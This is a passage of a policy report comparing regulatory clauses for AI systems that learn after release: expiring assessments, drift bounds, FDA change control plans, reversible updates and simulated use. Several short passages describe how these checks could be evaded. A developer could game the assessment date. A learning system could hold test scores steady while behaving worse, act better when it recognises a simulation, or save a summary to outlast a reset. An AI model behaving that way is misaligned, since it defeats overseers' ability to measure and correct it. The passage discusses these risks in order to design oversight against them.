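> An assessment expires six months after the developer completes it. The developer must then assess the system again in its current state, or restore the version it last assessed.

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez proposes that evaluation reports state a validity horizon, the period for which their results should hold. Anthropic's reports every three to six months and the EU code's six-monthly updates are similar, but both allow a developer to decide that little has changed. Under Barez's proposal, the old results would expire when the horizon passes, regardless of what the developer believes.

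That makes it the simplest option for all four cases, especially Case B, where a customer's agent may improve for months without anyone at the developer noticing. It protects poorly against sudden change. If a dangerous change is equally likely on any day, it will have existed for three months on average by the next assessment.

The work required does not depend on how dangerous a system is. An assistant that stores dietary preferences would need the same work as an agent that runs a company's servers, unless the law set longer intervals for systems that save only short facts. Shorter intervals for everyone would probably be counterproductive, because Anthropic's testing was rushed when it had to finish every three months.

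A developer that knows the assessment date can also prepare for it, for example by clearing its agents' notes or pausing nightly training a week beforehand, then letting the learning resume afterward. To prevent this, a regulator could pick a random day from the previous two months and require tests on the copy of the system from that day. The developer would have to keep copies, which it needs anyway to investigate incidents.

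### Reassess when the system has moved

> A developer must repeat the full assessment when the system's score on any test in its published framework differs by more than five points from the score in the last full assessment.

Barez calls such limits drift bounds. The developer would keep a system within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, and crossing the bound would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Anthropic's old rule about a fourfold increase in effective compute followed the same principle. The model clause covers falls as well as rises in test results, because a lower refusal rate can be as dangerous as a higher hacking score.

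This option suits Case C best, since the provider has one fixed version to test each morning. In Cases B and D, the developer would have to test many separate stores or sets of weights. In Case A, testing the assistant's conduct, such as whether it has become too agreeable, would be more useful than testing for dangerous skills.

Small tests raise false alarms. Suppose a system succeeds on about 30% of tasks and does not change. Its scores on two runs of a 400-task test will still differ by more than five percentage points about one time in eight. If a difference that large triggered an assessment, weekly testing would lead to about six needless assessments a year. With 1,600 tasks, there would be about one every ten years. But a test that large may be impractical for dangerous skills, where an expert can take days to write a single task.

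The easiest way around the clause is to choose tests on which scores are unlikely to change much. A system that already scores 99% cannot gain five points, and a system given a test far beyond its ability may score zero for years. A system that learns from its tests could also keep its scores steady while behaving worse elsewhere.

Barez suggests also measuring the inside of the network. If researchers had identified, say, the 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check after each batch of updates that all 50 were intact. That would take far less work than trying thousands of harmful requests, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. When he wrote in January, researchers did not have mature methods for tracking such features as a model learns. The check would also do little in Cases A and B, where the features stay intact and saved notes change how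 the model uses them.

### Approve a range of change in advance

> A developer may let a system change within limits that the regulator has approved, if the developer tests each change by the approved method. Any other change that could affect safety needs a new approval.

A medical device manufacturer normally needs new authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for changes from learning that the provider determines in advance, but the provider of a recruitment tool can set the limits on those changes without outside approval.

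#### What a plan contains

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), the FDA expects a plan to have three parts.

The description of modifications lists a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether they will be automatic, and whether every device will get the same ones. A manufacturer that wants a device to adapt to one hospital or one patient has to explain which local conditions justify the difference.

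The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain and test the system, and release each update to users. The manufacturer must keep test data separate from training data and set the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails because of the plan itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the version.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

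The FDA also recommends comparing every new version with both the original device and the most recent version, to catch small declines that add up across versions. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court for an injunction.

#### Two devices with plans

Caption Health's software uses ultrasound images to estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. In February 2023 the FDA authorized a version whose only new component was a plan for future changes. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*, the plan covers training on more data, using additional views of the heart, improving how the software runs the algorithm, and making it faster.

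New versions must meet numerical pass marks. For example, the software's estimates must typically fall within 9.2 percentage points of an expert's. The plan also requires a minimum share of new data in each test set and limits how often the company can reuse a set, because a developer that keeps testing on the same images will gradually fit its software to them.

In the original study of 186 patients, the software's typical error was 7.21 points, which is better than the pass mark requires. A later version could therefore be noticeably worse and still meet the mark. The plan's other criteria may prevent that, but this is why a good plan should protect the performance a system has already reached.

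In June 2026 the FDA added this type of device to its regulations. The order, *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (Federal Register, 2026), requires manufacturers to assess the risks of planned changes and give users a version history. The FDA lists misunderstanding by users as a risk in itself, because a doctor who does not know that the software has changed may misread its results. Users of a chat assistant have the same problem, which few AI rules address.

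IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues tested both versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). The new version found 44.6% of the fibrosis cases, compared with 41.0% for the old one, and was slightly better at ruling the disease out. Chance could explain both differences, but the study only had to show that the new version was less than ten points worse.

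Reusing those patients made the comparison precise and cheap, but it also carried over the weaknesses of the original data. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, and FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* cautions that the results might not hold for more modern equipment. A system can pass every test in its plan even when the test data no longer match the conditions in which it is used.

#### What the plans exclude

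A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and it can rarely change which patients or conditions the device is for. The FDA also expects a new submission for any significant change the plan does not describe, even a beneficial one.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the problem of AI agents developing new skills. Software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After one retraining, its false alarm rate and sensitivity are unchanged, but it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to offer that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A trigger based only on false alarm rate and sensitivity would have missed the new skill.

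In another example, a manufacturer makes a change that its plan describes, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. That also requires a new submission.

In principle, a plan can cover software that updates itself, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The agency considers this more complex and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for automatic updates. Neither of the real devices updates itself. Caption Health locks its algorithm before each release and supplies one version to the whole country, so its plan is more a precedent for frequent releases than for learning in use.

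#### Supporters and critics

Supporters, as in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, argue that one-time validation suits only a system that stays the same, and that approved change plans let patients benefit from better software sooner. Learning can also be safer, because patients, equipment and medical practice change and a fixed model gradually becomes less accurate.

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome a European Commission proposal to add such plans to EU medical-device law, but call them a partial answer. Manufacturers can plan only for changes they anticipate, and they often cannot anticipate changes to the most innovative devices. US experience also suggests that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. Freyer and colleagues conclude that plans do not suit open-ended adaptation, and they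 want the Commission to specify the evidence, monitoring and reassessment triggers for changes outside a plan.

Other researchers have focused on the device in use. Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that regulators should prioritise continuous risk monitoring over planning for future changes to an algorithm. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, Vokinger and colleagues favoured monitoring after approval together with standardised tests while a device learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider full tests at every step unrealistic for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. An expert can measure the correct answer for a heart scan, but nobody can list everything a general agent might learn to do.

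The approach therefore works well for Case C if the model has a narrow task, and reasonably well for Case D if every customer's version follows the same method. In Case A, a developer could list the kinds of facts an assistant may save. Case B fits worst, because such an agent is valuable for learning things its developer did not foresee. A plan could still limit the agent's tools, the size of its store and its scores on dangerous tasks.

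Regulators would carry much of the burden, since they would need staff who could judge a plan before release. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls the FDA's plans the most developed model from outside the EU for deciding how detailed a predetermined change must be under the AI Act. A developer could exploit a weak reviewer by proposing limits so wide that no plausible change would cross them.

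### Test every shared update and keep a way back

> Before an update reaches more than one customer, the developer must test it against the last version it fully assessed. The developer must be able to restore any version from the past year within 24 hours.

Parts of this are already normal practice. Cursor runs its test suites before each new version of Composer, and OpenAI took about a day to bring back the earlier GPT-4o after an update made it flatter users. In its guidance, the FDA prompts manufacturers to consider when they would return devices to a previous version. Barez would add detailed logs of what a model learned after release, which would help a developer decide which earlier version to restore.

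The clause is strongest for Case C, where one faulty update reaches everyone and one decision can reverse it. It covers Case B only when an organisation's agents share notes across several customers or when the developer pools those notes. It does not cover one user's memories in Case A. In Case D it covers a change to the common base model but not the weights that each customer's system learns separately.

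Storage would be a minor expense for a large developer. A model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, so a year of nightly copies would take up 146 terabytes. Testing would be harder, because a nightly schedule leaves only hours for it. The developer would need quick tests for most updates and a rule for holding back those with unclear results.

An unsafe system can pass a safety test by luck if the developer tries enough times. Suppose each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer trains 20 such versions and releases whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming their results are independent. This can happen unintentionally when a developer retrains until the tests pass. The developer should record every failed attempt and use fresh questions each time it tries again.

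The duty to restore an earlier version should cover shared data stores as well as weights, because restoring the old model does not remove what the bad version saved in them.

### Simulate months of use before release

> Before release, a developer must simulate use for as long as it will let the system learn, then test the system. When a live system has been learning for that long, the developer must pause or reset its learning until further tests are complete.

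Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running simulations in test environments they call "trajectory elicitation sandboxes". A trajectory is how a system's abilities and behaviour change as it learns. The sandbox puts copies of the system through many long series of sessions in parallel.

Evaluators can write the sequence of experiences themselves, which lets them compare conditions and try out attacks. They can also simulate users and surroundings that react to what the system does, so that one bad answer affects the next request, or let the system choose its own next task. The feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's review of its own work, and the system learns from it as the product would.

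Each run also produces training data for a predictive monitor. A training example records the system's state, the interactions that followed, and its measured behaviour afterwards. From many examples, the monitor learns to forecast a live system's behaviour from its current state and likely next inputs, for instance whether its hacking score will cross a threshold. The monitor should estimate its own uncertainty realistically, and raise a warning when a system becomes harder to predict or its inputs look like an attempt to steer it.

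Evidence that such monitors can work is still limited. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context, but it covers learning within a session, whereas Case B involves learning over months.

Their design suggestions, such as limiting a system's experience and pausing its learning, may therefore be more useful to a drafter for now. A developer could also reverse recent learning when a monitor can no longer track the system, or choose update rules that bring copies with slightly different histories back towards the same behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would be voluntary, that some developers would not adopt them, and that closing the gap will probably require a link to regulation, which they leave to future work.

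One way to make the link is to limit accumulated experience. Software can count days, updates and saved notes, so the limit would take effect even if nobody noticed a new skill. This helps greatly in Case B. In Case A, simulation would be fairly easy because a chat assistant's memories are short and similar. For Case D, evaluators could simulate several kinds of customer, including an employer with a biased hiring record. Case C is harder to simulate because the behaviour of millions of users is difficult to imitate and changes in response to the model.

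The tests would be expensive. An agent that handles 50 tasks a day completes about 9,100 in six months, so 300 simulated six-month runs would take about 2.7 million tasks. Resets would also take away some of what users are paying for. An assistant that forgot everything every year would annoy people, and an agent that lost its notes would repeat old mistakes. Pausing is less disruptive because the system keeps what it has learned up to the limit.

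A developer could meet the requirement with polite, predictable simulated users who never reward a shortcut. The system might also behave better if it recognised a simulation, a risk that Pacchiardi and colleagues raise for systems that choose their own tasks. A reset could have little effect if the system first wrote a summary of everything it knew and read it back afterwards, so the limit should count such summaries as stored experience.

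### Where a federal duty would start

A US federal law could use any of these options, but Congress would first have to decide what triggers a duty, such as a training run, a release or the state of the system in use.

A duty triggered by a training run would give the earliest warning. Cases C and D involve training, but in very many small runs. A provider that retrained separate weights for 500 customers every night would carry out 182,500 runs a year, so the law would need to set a minimum run size or a cumulative training total. The duty would not cover Cases A and B, which involve no training.

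Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, published with its compliance framework for California, would apply when a model is released or substantially modified, so, like the state laws, it would probably miss Cases A and B. It could cover Case C if the law specified which version to compare against, and Case D when the developer keeps the weights.

If Congress blocks state laws on AI development, as the draft by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte would, federal law will need its own trigger for updated models to keep Case C covered.

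Duties triggered by the state of the system cover all four cases, but they require the developer to keep examining it. Congress could avoid most of the uncertainty by using training compute to determine which developers have duties, and the system's age, stored experience and test scores to determine when those developers must act. A company would then know before training whether the law applied to it, and could learn that an assessment was due without a new release.

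### A combined clause

The options compensate for one another's weaknesses. A date works when nobody notices a change, a measured limit can work before the date arrives, and outside approval makes it harder to choose meaningless limits. One clause could combine them:

> A developer must assess a system in the form people use, including what it has saved and any weights that use has changed. The developer must also simulate use up to stated limits on time, stored experience and changes in test scores. An independent reviewer must approve those limits before release. The assessment expires after six months, or as soon as the system exceeds a limit. The developer must then repeat the assessment or restore a version within the limits. The developer must also test every shared update before releasing it and be able to reverse it.

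Suppose a developer simulates four months of work by a coding agent and the reviewer approves four months as the limit. After that, the agent keeps its existing notes but stops adding new ones until the developer has tested a sample of real memory stores. If the results are good, the reviewer can approve a longer period. A chat assistant that saves only short facts might not reach its limit for years, and its six-monthly assessment could be mostly tests of conduct.

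The clause depends on reviewers who understand the systems and can refuse a developer's limits. Without such reviewers, a developer could comply by writing generous limits and staying inside them. The clause also has little force once customers download a model's weights and train them on their own machines. A law could place the duty on whoever runs the learning, but that would burden small firms, and the rule would need to exempt harmless uses.

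The table shows what each option would cover in the four cases, assuming that the developer still controls the system.

| Option | A: assistant with memory | B: agent with notes and scripts | C: nightly retraining | D: weights for each customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System as used | Yes, once something prompts a test | Yes, once something prompts a test | Yes, once something prompts a test | Yes, through a sample of versions |
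| Fixed dates | Yes, with a delay | Yes, with a delay | Yes, with a delay | Yes, with a delay |
| Measured change | Mainly changes in conduct | Only if testers use real stores | Yes | Only for the versions tested |
| Range approved in advance | Permitted kinds of memory | Weakly, through limits on tools and stores | Yes, for a narrow task | Yes, if all versions follow one method |
| Tested, reversible updates | No | Only notes that customers share | Yes | Only changes to the common model |
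| Simulated use with limits | Yes | Yes | Partly, through a limit on updates | Partly, for the kinds of customer simulated |
| Combined clause | Yes, with light tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, through limits and samples |
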